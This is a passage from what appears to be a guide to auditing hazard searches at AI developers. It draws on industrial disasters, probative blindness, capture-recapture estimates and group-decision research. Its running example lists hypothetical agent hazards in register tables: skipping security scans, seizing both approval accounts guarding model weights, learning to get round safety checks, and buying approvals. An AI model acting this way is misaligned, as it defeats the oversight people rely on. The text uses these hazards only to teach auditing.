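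A recommendation that is only partly carried out can be as dangerous as one that is lost. In June 2013, a heat exchanger exploded at the Williams chemical plant in Geismar, Louisiana, killing two workers. The US Chemical Safety Board's *Williams Geismar Case Study* (2016) traces the explosion partly to valves the company added in 2001, which could cut the exchanger off from its pressure relief valve. The board found that the company had also failed to effectively complete a key recommendation meant to protect the exchanger. IChemE, the professional body for chemical engineers, dates the hazard analysis behind that recommendation to 2006, seven years before the explosion.

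When an AI developer writes an action, it should therefore decide what would prove that the action was done. In the entry on skipped security scans, the head of developer tools has until 30 June to block agents from editing build instructions. The proof could be a dated record of a test in which someone from another team had an agent try to edit the instructions and the edit failed. An email asking an engineer to set up the block would not prove that the block is in place.

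## Testing whether the techniques changed anything

An auditor has to compare what the company believed and planned before the search with what it believed and planned afterwards, because a filed workshop report doesn't prove that the workshop changed anything. Finding no change doesn't necessarily mean that anyone cheated, since people can sincerely run a search that was never going to find anything.

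### How a search becomes a ritual without anyone lying

*The Audit Society: Rituals of Verification* (1997), by Michael Power, an accounting scholar at the London School of Economics, describes one way this happened as auditing spread through British public life, including hospitals and universities. Auditors seldom have the time or expertise to judge the work itself, so they check the systems that control it. Organisations respond by building systems that are easy to check. Both sides feel reassured by the good paperwork, although nobody has looked closely at the surgery or the teaching.

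The same could happen at an AI developer. If an auditor asks for proof of horizon scanning, the safety team might start a log of everything it scans. The log is easy to audit, but each year the team might spend more time filling it in and less time reading. Similarly, if an auditor asks only for attendance lists, the team will focus on keeping good lists instead of on the search itself.

Rae and Alexander (2017), in *Probative blindness and false assurance about safety*, call a safety activity probatively blind if it gives people confidence "disproportionate to the knowledge it provides about real problems". This requires that somebody carried out a particular activity, that people intended or believed it would provide new information about safety, and that it didn't change what the decision makers believed. A poster campaign doesn't count, because nobody expects to learn anything from it.

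Their clearest example is the lithium batteries of the Boeing 787, two of which failed in January 2013. The manufacturer, GS Yuasa, put every battery through a CT scanner to look for wrinkles and stray particles, and rejected fewer than one in a hundred. Accident investigators later found that the scanner's resolution was too low to show either defect. Someone could probably have discovered this in a morning by scanning a battery known to have one.

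GS Yuasa drove a nail through one cell in a single documented test and concluded that a short circuit would not spread to other cells. Thales then used GS Yuasa's figures in its risk calculations, Boeing reviewed Thales's analysis, and the US aviation regulator reviewed Boeing's. The final assessment put the chance of a cell venting smoke at less than one in ten million flight hours, but both failures happened within the first 52,000 flight hours.

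Rae and Alexander trace such failures to the two jobs of most safety work: finding out whether something is safe, and demonstrating to managers, customers and regulators that it is. Both jobs are legitimate, but people who set out to demonstrate safety tend to plan on finding nothing, and if a problem turns up, they find it easier to doubt the test than the project. Rae and Alexander suggest seven conditions that make this more likely. The right-hand column translates them for an AI developer.

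| Condition | What an auditor could look for |
|---|---|
| People already believe the system is safe | A launch memo, older than the session, that rates the risk as low |
| The aim has shifted from safety to compliance | A session brief that cites a clause of the EU Code but asks no question |
| Success means finding no problems | A bonus that depends on the launch date |
| Managers want certainty | Summaries that give one estimate and omit the range |
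| The team lacks skill or information | A session about agents with nobody present who has used them |
| Safety staff work apart from the builders | Notes that describe an older version of the system |
| Problems would be hard to act on | No time or budget between the session and the release |

These seven conditions are hypotheses, because Rae and Alexander worked with hindsight from official reports on four disasters and did not compare them with projects that ended well. They also think many organisations, perhaps most, work under similar conditions. An auditor should therefore use the list to decide what to investigate more closely, and shouldn't fail a company for meeting three of the seven.

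One of the four disasters involved risk workshops much like those an AI developer would hold. In February 2009 the Australian government announced subsidies for home insulation, which brought many inexperienced installers into the trade. At a meeting that month, industry representatives told officials about deaths in New Zealand involving foil insulation, but the officials did not ask for more information. The programme office held risk workshops on 3 and 23 March and finalised its risk register on 9 April. Successive drafts of the project plan suggest that concern about training and workplace safety faded over these weeks, and the register included neither topic. Four installers died between October 2009 and February 2010, two of them electrocuted while working with foil and metal staples.

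A search can therefore leave an organisation knowing less than it did before. An auditor who read only the finished register would have missed this, because the evidence was in the drafts of another document. It also didn't help that the department and its outside consultants each thought the other was supplying the expertise. The consultants later said they had only facilitated while the department identified the risks, and the department said it had hired them as experts.

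### The aircraft that everyone assumed was safe

On 2 September 2006, RAF Nimrod XV230, a reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan just after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), the report of an inquiry led by the senior barrister Charles Haddon-Cave, concluded that a hot-air pipe had ignited fuel, which had most likely overflowed during the refuelling.

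A hazard analysis should have caught this. From 2002, British military aircraft needed a safety case, which sets out an aircraft's hazards and the argument that it is acceptably safe. The manufacturer BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence project team drew up the Nimrod's safety case between 2001 and 2005, with the company QinetiQ as independent adviser. The work took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to a passage of the review quoted in the London Review of Books.

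The review's executive summary, reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, blames a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". *MASSC Issue 3*, the UK Military Aviation Authority's manual on safety cases, gives the same figure for open hazards but puts the unclassified share at over 30%. Some hazards were both open and unclassified, so adding the percentages would count them twice. One of these was H73, the fire risk from the hot-air pipe, which the ministry's team later rated "Tolerable".

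*MASSC Issue 3* lists some of the errors. According to the safety case, the area where the fire broke out had a fire detection and suppression system, but it didn't. The safety case described the pipe as used only during engine start, but crews routinely used it throughout a flight. It put the chance of a leak from a fuel coupling at one in a million flying hours, but by 2006 the fleet was having about one leak a fortnight. People who flew or repaired Nimrods could have corrected most of these errors, but operators at RAF Kinloss did not know that the safety case existed.

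QinetiQ signed off the work without reading any of BAE Systems' reports. An auditor who asked only whether an independent adviser had approved the analysis would have been told that one had.

Haddon-Cave found that BAE Systems deliberately did not tell its customer how many hazards it had left open. In its *Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230* (2009), the company accepted full responsibility for failings in how it had applied its own procedures, and apologised. The customer and the adviser probably didn't notice the omission because they assumed the aircraft was safe. A developer whose agents have run for a year without hurting anyone has a far shorter record than the Nimrod had, but its staff could easily assume the agents are safe.

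Haddon-Cave (2013), in *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety*, called the result "paper safety" and warned against the false comfort of compliance. Safety case auditors tended to check the process rather than the substance. The review cites a former railway inspector who had complained that auditors followed paper trails and seldom asked whether the safety case was adequate.

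### What each kind of evidence is worth

An auditor of a hazard search will receive six main kinds of evidence. The table runs from weakest to strongest.

| Evidence | What it supports | How someone could fake it |
|---|---|---|
| Policy text | The company once intended to search | Copy another company's policy |
| Attendance list | Certain people were probably in the room | Add names later, or have people sign in and answer email |
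| Slides | Somebody reported a result | Write them before the session, or leave out the bad news |
| Dated raw output | People had particular ideas on a particular day | Write it afterwards and backdate it |
| Differences between register versions | The official list of risks changed | Hold back known hazards and enter them after the session |
| Changed tests, budgets or release decisions | The company spent or gave up something | Credit the session with a change already planned |

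Slides are weak evidence even when nobody forges them. Before a space shuttle flight in 2002, briefing slides stated that the external fuel tank was safe to fly. An accompanying report put the probability that no insulating foam would break off one area of the tank at 99%. Rae and Alexander describe how the calculation left out several known losses and counted flights with no record as flights with no loss. A later review put the chance of losing foam at about 10%. On the next flight, foam from that area hit the wing of the shuttle Columbia, which broke up on its return.

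Raw output is easier to forge than it used to be, because somebody with a language model can produce eight typed sheets in eight different styles, spelling mistakes included, in about a minute. Photographs of handwritten sheets are still better evidence, particularly if the facilitator sends them to the auditor the day they are written.

A changed decision is the best evidence because the company has to give something up to make it. In the continuing example, one expert's point about the ten-minute rule led the developer to delay its agents' access to both approval accounts. A company that wanted only a good-looking file would have had little reason to do that. The auditor still has to check that nobody had already planned the delay for another reason.

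### Tracing candidates forwards and entries backwards

The easiest tests use the company's own files. In a forward trace, the auditor picks candidate hazards from the raw notes and follows each to a new entry, a changed entry or the rejection log. The auditor should start from the sheets and whiteboards, since a typed list may already omit some candidates.

Of the 30 new candidates from the May sessions, 22 have a recorded decision and eight don't. An auditor with less time could have checked ten candidates chosen at random, with a 98% chance of including at least one of the eight. If only one candidate had lacked a decision, a sample of ten would have missed it two times in three. The auditor has to choose the sample, because a helpful employee will naturally suggest the candidates with the best paperwork.

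The auditor should then look at what the missing candidates have in common. If all eight were on the last page of the whiteboard, somebody probably forgot to photograph it. If all eight concern the company's most profitable product, carelessness is a less likely explanation. If each, like "Summaries got rosier", came from only one person, the company may habitually drop ideas that only one person raises.

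A backward trace starts from the register. For each new entry, the auditor searches email, chat, tickets, older drafts and public risk lists for the earliest appearance of the idea. The search has to cover several ways of describing the mechanism, as an engineer who saw a problem in March won't have used the register's words. Here is what it finds for the developer's six new entries:

| New entry | Earliest trace |
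|---|---|
| Agents leave tips that lead others to skip security scans | An engineer's email of 22 April |
| The ticket agent merges a report of dangerous behaviour into a routine bug | A support manager's email of 3 March |
| Customers become emotionally dependent on an agent | A public list of AI risks, almost word for word |
| Agents control both accounts that guard the model's weights | A pre-mortem sheet of 14 May |
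| Training on fast results teaches agents to get round safety checks | The pharmacy workshop |
| Agents buy approvals from strangers | The pharmacy workshop |

The company might claim that its sessions discovered six hazards, but the evidence supports that claim for only three. Even for those three, the auditor knows only that no earlier trace was found. Someone may have thought of them before the sessions without recording it.

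The two entries with older emails can still show that the techniques changed something. Suppose the engineer told one colleague about the wiki tips, nothing happened for three weeks, and the pre-mortem then gave the hazard an owner and a deadline. The pre-mortem didn't discover the hazard, but it had a real effect. It would be different if the email came from the head of risk and asked the facilitator to make sure the session "found" the problem. The auditor therefore has to read the emails as well as check their dates.

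The copied entry may also belong in the register if it was missing, but one person with the public list could have added it in ten minutes. If nobody adapted the wording to the company's own agents, the entry may be there only to inflate the total.

### Comparing dates

A session can't have influenced a decision that managers had already made. On the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig, where a blowout in 2010 killed 11 people, the crew used the cement in the well before its final laboratory test was finished. During the space shuttle Columbia's last flight, before any analysis had started, managers officially said they believed the foam strike was not a safety issue. Rae and Alexander include both in their case studies.

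For a hazard search, the auditor needs the dates of five events: the decision the session should have informed, the session, the panel's verdict on each candidate, the change to the register, and the resulting action. In the example, the pre-mortem was on 14 May and the panel met on 28 May, which left a month to act before the agents' access was due to start on 1 July. If sales staff had promised the new features to customers on 10 May, the session would have been much less likely to change anything.

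Dates typed in a document prove little. Version histories, email server records and calendar records are harder to alter, and the auditor should ask for them directly from whoever runs the systems. The auditor should check the timing of budget records in the same way. If the company presents a new monitoring tool as a result of the workshop, the purchase request should have been made after the workshop.

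### Asking people separately

Files can't show why something happened, so the auditor next talks to two or three participants, one at a time and without their managers. It is better to ask what surprised them and what happened to the ideas they raised than to ask whether the session was useful, because nearly everyone will say it was.

In the example, the person who wrote "Summaries got rosier" assumed that the facilitator had typed it up, and the facilitator assumed that the head of testing had. The files show only that there is a gap, and a ten-minute conversation explains why.

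Interviews can also contradict the minutes. In the Australian case, an industry representative recalled trying to raise safety at a meeting and hearing the chairman say something like "we will note that and move on". The minutes did not match this account.

The auditor should also question the people who received the results. At the later Royal Commission, a questioner asked the responsible minister whether he should have found out how large the remaining risk was. The minister said no, because the next sentence of his briefing described how officials proposed to manage it. An auditor could ask an executive at an AI developer to describe, without notes, one hazard from the latest search and what the company did about it. An executive who remembers only that the company completed the process has probably learned nothing about the hazards.

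Memory is unreliable, and people who sense trouble will defend themselves. Rae and Alexander consider actions better evidence of belief than later testimony, provided that the people involved behaved reasonably. Part of their evidence that the Australian officials' beliefs hadn't changed was that the officials didn't then ask about the deaths in New Zealand. An auditor can likewise ask participants what they did differently the following week.

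### Watching a session

Nuclear engineers have a well-developed way to watch experts at work. In the 1980s, two large studies used expert judgement to estimate earthquake hazards at nuclear plants in the eastern United States and reached very different results for the same sites. US government agencies and the power industry's research institute then set up the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC). Its 1997 report concluded that many of the main pitfalls lay in how people ran such studies rather than in the seismology.

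The SSHAC process has four levels of effort, and the upper two require a participatory peer review panel of independent experts who follow the study from the start. They comment on the plan, observe the workshops, and send written comments to the people in charge, who have to respond. They check both the technical content and the process, including whether the team considered the full range of defensible views and explained its choices. At the end, the panel writes a letter with its conclusions, which becomes part of the record.

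The main advantage of a panel is that its members can object before the work is done. A member who sees the plan for a pre-mortem can point out a week in advance that the facilitator intends to display last year's register on the screen. If a reviewer first sees a study when it is complete, changes are expensive and everyone involved will hope there are no objections.

An AI developer could use a panel of two or three people from outside the product team, at least one of them from outside the company. They would read the prompt and the guest list beforehand, sit at the back during the session, and send comments within two days. They would also attend the meeting that accepts or rejects candidates. During the session, they should note anything people say that doesn't get written on the board, and how the facilitator handles ideas he or she doesn't understand.

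People behave better when somebody is watching. If the observed session produces 30 new candidates and the previous four produced two each, the auditor has learned that the company can produce many candidates but usually doesn't. Panel members can also grow attached to a study they helped shape, so somebody else should write the final audit. Earthquake experts can judge one another's models against a large body of shared data, but reviewers of unprecedented AI hazards have much less data and will often be able to judge only the process.

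### Repeating the search with a fresh group

The most expensive test is to run the search again with different people. They get the same plan and the copy of the register from before the first sessions, but none of the results. In the example, the fresh group produces 20 new candidates. Eight of them match candidates from the May sessions, and those sessions missed the other 12.

The overlap allows a rough estimate of how many candidates there are to find. Biologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to count fish in a lake. They catch some fish, mark them, put them back, and later see what share of a second catch has marks. Here, the first sessions had already found 8 of the fresh group's 20 candidates, or 40%. If they found 40% of all the candidates, and they found 30, the total is:

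*total* = 30 × 20 ÷ 8 = 75

The two groups together found 42 different candidates, so about 33 would remain unfound. With numbers this small, chance strongly affects the estimate. A standard correction for small samples lowers the estimated total from about 75 to 71, with a 95% range of roughly 43 to 100.

The true number is probably higher, because the formula assumes that every candidate is equally easy to find. Some are obvious, and both groups will tend to find the same ones. Suppose there are really 150 candidates, of which 40 are obvious and 110 obscure:

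| | Exist | First sessions find | Fresh group finds | Both find, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious | 40 | 20 | 15 | 7.5 |
| Obscure | 110 | 10 | 5 | 0.5 |
| Total | 150 | 30 | 20 | 8 |

The totals are the same as in the example, so the formula again gives 75, but the right answer is 150. Candidates that nobody at the company could think of don't affect the calculation, so there could be 1,000 of them and the estimate would still be 75. This is a serious problem because two groups of colleagues have read the same documents, used the same agents and learned to trust the same safeguards.

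The estimate can also be too high. If the auditor decides that "agents buy approvals" and "agents hire people to press confirm" are different ideas, the overlap falls from eight to seven and the estimate rises to 86. Two people should therefore match the candidates independently, before anyone calculates a total. Choosing a fresh group that thinks very differently from the first would also raise the estimate, because the two groups would share fewer ideas.

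The estimate of 75 is for candidates, not real hazards, and only ten of the first 30 candidates changed the register. The 12 new candidates are more useful than the estimate because the panel can judge each of them. If three turn out to be serious, the auditor has found a real weakness in the original search.

A small overlap is not by itself a sign of ritual use. Rae and Alexander cite a European comparison of chemical risk assessments as evidence that results vary greatly with who does the analysis. A nearly complete overlap could be more suspicious, since the fresh group might have seen the first group's results.

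### When an honest search changes nothing

A company could do everything properly and still have no changes to show. Suppose the developer holds another pre-mortem in September about a small update to the pharmacy agent. People raise 15 candidates, the panel rejects all of them, and the register stays the same. Under a strict reading of Rae and Alexander's third condition, this would be probative blindness, because nobody's beliefs changed. Their shorter definition is fairer to an honest search, because under it the session was blind only if people came away more confident than the session justified.

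The rejection log is the best way to tell the two apart. These are two versions of the same three rejections:

| Candidate | Reason from a serious panel | Reason from a ritual |
|---|---|---|
| The agent orders drugs for a pharmacy that has closed | Orders need a current licence number; on 9 September a tester tried three closed pharmacies, and all three orders failed | Covered by existing controls |
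| The agent splits a large order to stay under the limit | The limit applies to a week's orders combined; an engineer checked the code | Low likelihood |
| The agent learns which pharmacists approve without reading | The agent can't see who approves; reopen if names appear in its logs | Too speculative |

Evidence could disprove any of the reasons in the middle column. The reasons in the right column would fit almost any candidate, so a panel could have written them without reading the candidates.

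The auditor should pick a few of the reasons and check the facts in them, because someone could get 15 detailed, well-written reasons from a language model on the morning of the audit. For example, the tester's three failed orders should appear in the system's own logs for 9 September. If they do, somebody took that candidate seriously. If the logs show that one of the orders succeeded, the panel may have been sincere but careless, and the candidate should be reviewed again.

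Several searches in a row that change nothing are harder to excuse than one. Suppose a well-run search of a substantially changed system alters the register seven times in ten. One search without changes would then be unremarkable, but four in a row would happen less than 1% of the time. Nobody has measured the real rate, and it will be lower for small updates, so a run like this is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove the searches were inadequate.

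The auditor can also copy the test that would have exposed the battery scanner. The auditor writes a believable hazard that the register lacks, asks one participant to raise it as their own, and tracks what happens to it. If the process works, the panel should accept or reject the hazard and give a reason. The head of risk has to know about the test in advance, and somebody has to label the planted hazard afterwards so that nobody mistakes it for a real discovery.

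Finally, the auditor should check how the company described the empty result. "Six people spent two hours on the update and raised nothing that the panel accepted" is a fair summary for executives. "The pre-mortem confirmed that the update is safe" greatly overstates what a two-hour meeting can establish.

### How to word the finding

An audit report should claim no more than its evidence supports. For the example, that could mean the following:

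| What the auditor has | Wording it supports |
|---|---|
| Policy, attendance lists and slides | "The company held three sessions in May. We cannot tell whether they could have found a new hazard." |
| A forward trace | "The sessions produced 30 new candidates. The company recorded decisions on 22 and could not account for eight." |
| A backward trace | "For three of the six new entries, we found no source older than the sessions." |
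| A changed decision, with dates | "The company delayed its agents' access to two accounts after an expert raised a concern. We found no earlier plan to do so." |
| A repeat by a fresh group | "A second group raised 12 candidates that the sessions had missed. We do not know how many others exist." |

The company could dispute something in each of these sentences by producing a document. It couldn't do that with "The company has a robust and comprehensive process", and "comprehensive" is also a claim about hazards that nobody has thought of. The estimate of 75 belongs in an appendix with its assumptions, because readers will otherwise remember it as the number of hazards.

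The auditor can reach different conclusions about different parts of the search, which a single overall grade would hide. Here, the auditor has reasonable assurance that the sessions changed the register and at least one decision, but not that the company considers every candidate, since it lost more than a quarter of them. Auditors who can't reach reasonable assurance should also explain why, as *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) requires of those who audit large online platforms.

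Negative findings need the same care. "We found no evidence that the session had any effect" may be true only because the company kept poor records. "The session had no effect" is a stronger claim, which requires good records and a thorough search. "The company held the session for show" is stronger still because it is a claim about intent. Conclusions dated before the session, or an email in which someone asks for a workshop "for the file", could justify it. Without such evidence, the auditor can write that the session took place after executives had approved the release, that it changed nothing, and that the company nevertheless cited it as evidence of safety.

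## Checking that the participants differed in ways that mattered

Repeating a search with a second group helps little if the second group thinks like the first. The developer in the example tried to bring in people who thought differently from its staff. Five of the 14 participants in the May sessions came from outside the company: a pharmacist, a former fraud investigator, an academic who studies groups of AI agents, a security consultant, and a customer's IT manager. The auditor has to find out whether these five differed from the staff in ways that could help the search, and whether the company used what they knew.

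### What the differences are for

In a hazard search, it helps if the participants know different things. Suppose the pharmacist knows that weekend staff at small pharmacies often share one login, and the engineer who built the ordering agent knows that it treats every logged-in user as the pharmacist. Neither fact is alarming alone, but together they mean that the agent could accept an assistant's click as a pharmacist's approval.

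People who know the same facts can still picture the system differently. An engineer may think of an approval as a step that returns yes or no, while a pharmacist pictures a tired person with a queue at the counter. They will ask different questions about what could go wrong.

The participants' interests matter too. An employee whose bonus depends on the launch date has a reason not to find a problem, and so does an outside consultant who hopes for another contract.

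Demographic variety does not ensure that participants think about a problem differently. Hong and Page (2004), in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*, distinguish "identity diversity", meaning differences in demographics, culture, training and expertise, from "functional diversity", meaning differences in how people represent problems and try to solve them. Five engineers of different ages and nationalities who trained in the same laboratory may all picture the agents in the same way, although people's backgrounds often do affect what they notice. A company may also want a demographically varied staff because it is fair. Hong and Page warn that identity-diverse groups often have more conflict, more trouble communicating and less trust.

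The case for including affected groups is partly moral, since people who may be harmed have a claim to be heard before someone else accepts the risk. Tantalaki and colleagues use the term "passive" stakeholders for people whom a system may affect substantially but who have no part in building or running it. Laypeople may also point out everyday consequences that experts overlook. Under EU platform law, large platforms are likewise expected to test their assumptions with affected groups. But a patient who takes restricted drugs can't be expected to know how agents share a log, and one such patient can't speak for all the others.

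The company should therefore record why it invited each person. Otherwise, it could later cite the presence of a patient's representative as proof that somebody challenged the engineering.

### The dispute over Hong and Page's theorem

The best-known argument that variety beats talent is a mathematical one by Hong and Page. They simulated problem solvers looking for the highest value among 2,000 points on a circle, where each point had a random value between 0 and 100. Each solver had three step sizes, such as 1, 4 and 11. It checked the points at those distances ahead, moved whenever it found a higher value, and stopped when none of the three steps led to one. In a group, each solver started where the previous one had stopped.

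Ten solvers picked at random reached an average of 94.53, while the ten that did best individually reached 92.56. The best solvers used similar steps, so they tended to get stuck in the same places. However, the solvers in the random group were only slightly less able. In one typical run, the best solver scored 87.3 alone and the worst scored 84.3. The result therefore doesn't support inviting people who know nothing relevant.

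Hong and Page also proved that a group drawn at random from a large enough pool of solvers will beat a group of the pool's best individuals. The proof assumes that no solver always finds the best answer, that whenever one gets stuck another can improve on its answer, and that one solver is better than all the others.

*Does Diversity Trump Ability?*, a 2014 paper by the mathematician Thompson, objects that the theorem does little more than restate its assumptions. She illustrates this with a die whose six faces stand for six different solvers. If you roll it 50 times, the resulting group almost certainly includes all six, who by assumption always find the answer together. If you roll it 10,000 times and keep the best 50, you almost certainly get 50 copies of the single best solver, who by assumption sometimes fails. The mixed group does better, but real employers don't choose among identical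 candidates. Thompson also showed that the theorem was false as stated and needed the extra condition that no two answers have the same value.

She also criticised the simulation. When she assembled groups with the highest possible score on Hong and Page's measure of diversity, they did worse than the median of 200 random groups. She concluded that the simulation showed the benefits of randomness.

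Grim, Singer and colleagues (2019) explain this better in *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities*. Hong and Page's measure compares two solvers' steps position by position, so it counts (5, 6, 9) and (9, 5, 6) as completely different even though both solvers check the same three distances. Grim and colleagues confirmed the original result, with the random group beating the group of best individual solvers in 97.6% of 1,000 runs. But groups they built to cover as many distances as possible beat the random groups.

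Grim and colleagues found that whether random groups beat groups of top performers depends on the problem. On Hong and Page's circle, a solver that does well on one set of random values has no advantage on the next, so its success is mostly luck. When Grim and colleagues made neighbouring points more alike, skill carried over from one problem to another, and groups of top performers did slightly better than random groups. Random groups did better again when the range of available step sizes grew.

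Other papers are more critical of the theorem. *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023) revises the assumptions and derives an opposite theorem, "Ability trumps diversity". *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?* cites evidence that variety matters more for estimating a quantity and ability more for solving hard technical problems. On that evidence, the developer should want a mixed panel to estimate how often agents will buy approvals, but its best engineer to work out whether an agent can reach both approval accounts.

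It is unclear which kind of problem a search for unprecedented hazards resembles. Skill at finding faults in ordinary software probably carries over only partly to thousands of interacting agents, which would favour variety, but nobody has measured this. The simulation also leaves out the difficulty of persuading others. Its solvers all recognise a better answer as soon as one of them finds it, whereas a pharmacist who spots a hazard still has to convince a panel. A company therefore can't cite Hong and Page as evidence that its workshop worked. The useful idea from the dispute is coverage, meaning whether each person brings something the others lack.

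### Groups talk about what everyone already knows

A group can have all the knowledge it needs and still not use it. Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, asked groups of four students to choose the best of three candidates for student body president. Candidate A had eight good points, and the other two had four each. In some groups every member read everything, while in the others each member read all four of A's bad points but only two of the good ones, so the group could see A's full merits only by pooling what members knew. Psychologists call this a hidden profile.

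Of the 18 fully informed groups, 83% chose A. Of the 38 groups with divided information, only 18% did, although Stasser and Titus had told everyone that other members might know things they didn't. Discussion mostly reinforced what people already believed. All seven of the divided groups that chose A started with at least two members who preferred it. A participant who is alone in seeing a hazard starts with no one who agrees.

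Lu and colleagues later did a meta-analysis of 65 such studies. *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing* reports that they found groups were eight times less likely to reach the best decision with a hidden profile than when everyone had all the information. Inviting more people doesn't solve the problem, since larger groups tend to talk longer and spend more of the discussion on what everybody knows.

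In these experiments, the options were fixed and the full set of facts favoured one of them, whereas people searching for hazards have to come up with the options themselves. The findings therefore apply more directly to the panel that accepts or rejects candidates than to the sessions that produce them. Still, the example contains a hidden profile. Only one of the five experts who estimated the risk to the model's weights treated the ten-minute rule as important, and the others considered it only because the procedure made her write down her reasons.

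Outsiders may also share less of what they know if they first meet the team five minutes before the session. In *Group composition and decision making*, Gruenfeld, Mannix and Neale asked groups of three to identify the suspect in a criminal case. When everyone had all the clues, groups of strangers did best. When each person had different clues, groups in which at least two members knew one another did best, because strangers tended to add up their opinions instead of pooling their information. A call with the outsider a few days before the session would be an easy precaution.

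How participants are grouped may also matter. *Clustering knowledge and dispersing abilities enhances collective problem solving in a network* (Gomez and Lazer, 2019) describes a computer model in which people with different abilities did better when they were mixed throughout the network. People with different knowledge did better in the long run when they worked mainly with others like themselves, because the variety in the whole network then lasted longer. A developer could try this by having the engineers and the pharmacy people write separate chains of events before comparing them, though a two-hour workshop may be too short for the advantage to appear.

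### What existing rules let an auditor verify

The US federal process-safety rule, 29 CFR 1910.119, specifies who must analyse a chemical plant's hazards. The team needs expertise in engineering and process operations, experience of the particular process, and a facilitator who knows the method, according to Louisiana Law Blog's summary. A parallel rule, 40 CFR 68.67, reproduced in J. J. Keller's *Process hazard analysis*, requires the person with experience of the process to be an employee and the company to document who was on the team.

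An auditor can check each of these against a named person. If the company says that someone knows the process, the auditor can check shift records to see whether that person has worked on it. An AI developer could similarly require every session on coding agents to include somebody who has used them in the past month and somebody trained to run the exercise.

The workplace safety regulator OSHA also requires employers to consult employees on these analyses, give them access to the results, and compile written information about the process before the analysis starts. An auditor can check the last requirement by comparing dates. A team made up entirely of the plant's own staff could still satisfy the whole rule. That may be reasonable where most hazards are familiar and the operators know them best, but it is a weak safeguard against a hazard that the whole staff has overlooked.

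The voluntary AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards institute, is broader and looser. The 2023 version says that a diverse team should inform decisions about AI risk, and lists demographics, disciplines, experience, expertise and backgrounds as examples of diversity. It sets no minimum for any of these, so twelve machine learning engineers from eight countries could claim to qualify, as could an engineer, a nurse and a pharmacist from the same town. An auditor can verify that the company defined what it meant by a diverse team and assembled one that met the definition, but not that the team was suitable for finding hazards.

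### Comparing the guest list with what the search needed

The auditor can test suitability with a matrix that sets the knowledge a search needed against the people who attended. This one is for the pharmacy workshop:

| Knowledge needed | Who had it first-hand | How the auditor checks |
|---|---|---|
| How pharmacists confirm orders on a busy day | The pharmacist | Current work at a pharmacy counter |
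| How the agent decides what to do next | An engineer | Recent changes to the agent's code |
| Which orders become training data | A training engineer | Authorship of the selection rules |
| How people sell fake approvals | The former fraud investigator | Past cases |
| What a wholesaler does with a strange order | Nobody | A gap to raise with the company |

The wholesaler's absence matters because a wholesaler might stop an order for tablets ten times too strong, or might ship it without checking. The company should draw up the left-hand column before it invites anyone, or it will be tempted to list only what its guests know. Even an honest list leaves out knowledge that nobody realised was relevant, so it helps to keep a seat or two for people the outsiders suggest.

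To check whether participants understand the system differently, the facilitator can ask each of them before the session to sketch how an order gets approved. If all six sketches end with an attentive pharmacist, the whole group is assuming that the pharmacist will be attentive, and somebody should question that assumption.

Each outsider should declare any income in the past three years from the developer, its investors and its competitors. Ziosi and colleagues describe early AI audits that companies called external even though the developer chose and paid the assessor, set the scope, and in some cases could veto publication. Proposed remedies include publicly declaring conflicts of interest, pooling funding, and having a regulator keep lists of auditors and assign them in rotation. A tie needn't disqualify an outsider, since a consultant who has worked for the company will know its systems.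 But if all five outsiders depended on the developer for their income, nobody in the session had interests independent of the developer's.

The auditor should ask for the first draft of the invitation list as well as the final one. If the head of the product removed a known critic and added a friendly consultant, the emails will probably show it.

**Information beforehand.** If the staff had the full plan for a week and the outsiders received four slides the night before, the outsiders would spend much of the session asking basic questions. A low number of ideas from them would then be weak evidence of their ability.

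Speaking time is easy to measure from a recording, and an outsider who spoke for 40 seconds in two hours probably contributed little. Speaking a lot is weaker evidence that an outsider contributed much. The British Psychological Society reports a meta-analysis of 72 studies in which groups that talked more tended to share less of the information that only some members had. In Winquist and Larson's *Information pooling* (1998), groups of three chose between two professors, and the quality of their decisions depended only on how much of this information they discussed. The auditor can check for something similar by finding the ideas that appear on only one pre-mortem sheet and counting how many the group discussed.

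### Tracing who originated each candidate

If the facilitator kept the individual sheets and the whiteboard's version history, the auditor can work out who first raised each of the 30 new candidates and what became of it:

| | Five outsiders | Nine staff |
|---|---|---|
| New candidates | 12 | 18 |
| Became new entries | 1 | 5 |
| Changed existing entries | 1 | 3 |
| Rejected, with reasons | 5 | 7 |
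| No record | 5 | 3 |

The outsiders made up 36% of the participants and raised 40% of the candidates, so they did take part. But only one of their 12 candidates became an entry, compared with five of the staff's 18. The company seems to have invited outsiders and then largely ignored them.

Before writing that, the auditor should work out how often chance would produce the same result. If the panel had drawn its six entries from a hat, outsiders would have had 2.4 of them on average. There are 593,775 ways to choose six candidates from 30. Of these, 18,564 include no outsider's candidate and 102,816 include exactly one:

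*chance of one or none* = (18,564 + 102,816) ÷ 593,775 ≈ 20%

A panel that paid no attention to who raised an idea would therefore produce a result this lopsided about one time in five. That justifies asking questions, but not reporting bias. If none of the six entries had come from an outsider, the chance would have been about 3%.

The result also depends on who gets credit for a single shared idea. Three of the eight pre-mortem sheets contained the hazard about the agent that tidies tickets. If one of those sheets was the academic's and the company credited a colleague, the outsiders really had 13 candidates and two entries, and chance would produce a result at least that lopsided nearly half the time. The auditor should therefore decide how to credit shared ideas before counting.

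If later searches showed the same proportions, the probability would fall to about 6% with twice as many candidates and 2% with three times as many. Even then, the panel might have had good reasons for its rejections, because outsiders who don't know about a safeguard will suggest hazards that it already prevents. The rejection log should show whether that happened.

The auditor doesn't need statistics to follow up on the five outsiders' candidates with no record, because the company should be able to account for every candidate, whoever raised it. For the rest, a better test than counting is to have two people who weren't on the panel judge the candidates again, with names removed and the wording made similar. If they would admit four of the outsiders' candidates where the panel admitted one, the auditor can ask the panel to explain the difference. The auditor should also ask the outsiders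 whether they raised everything they had thought of, since fear of losing work can keep people quiet.

### When outsiders may not see the model

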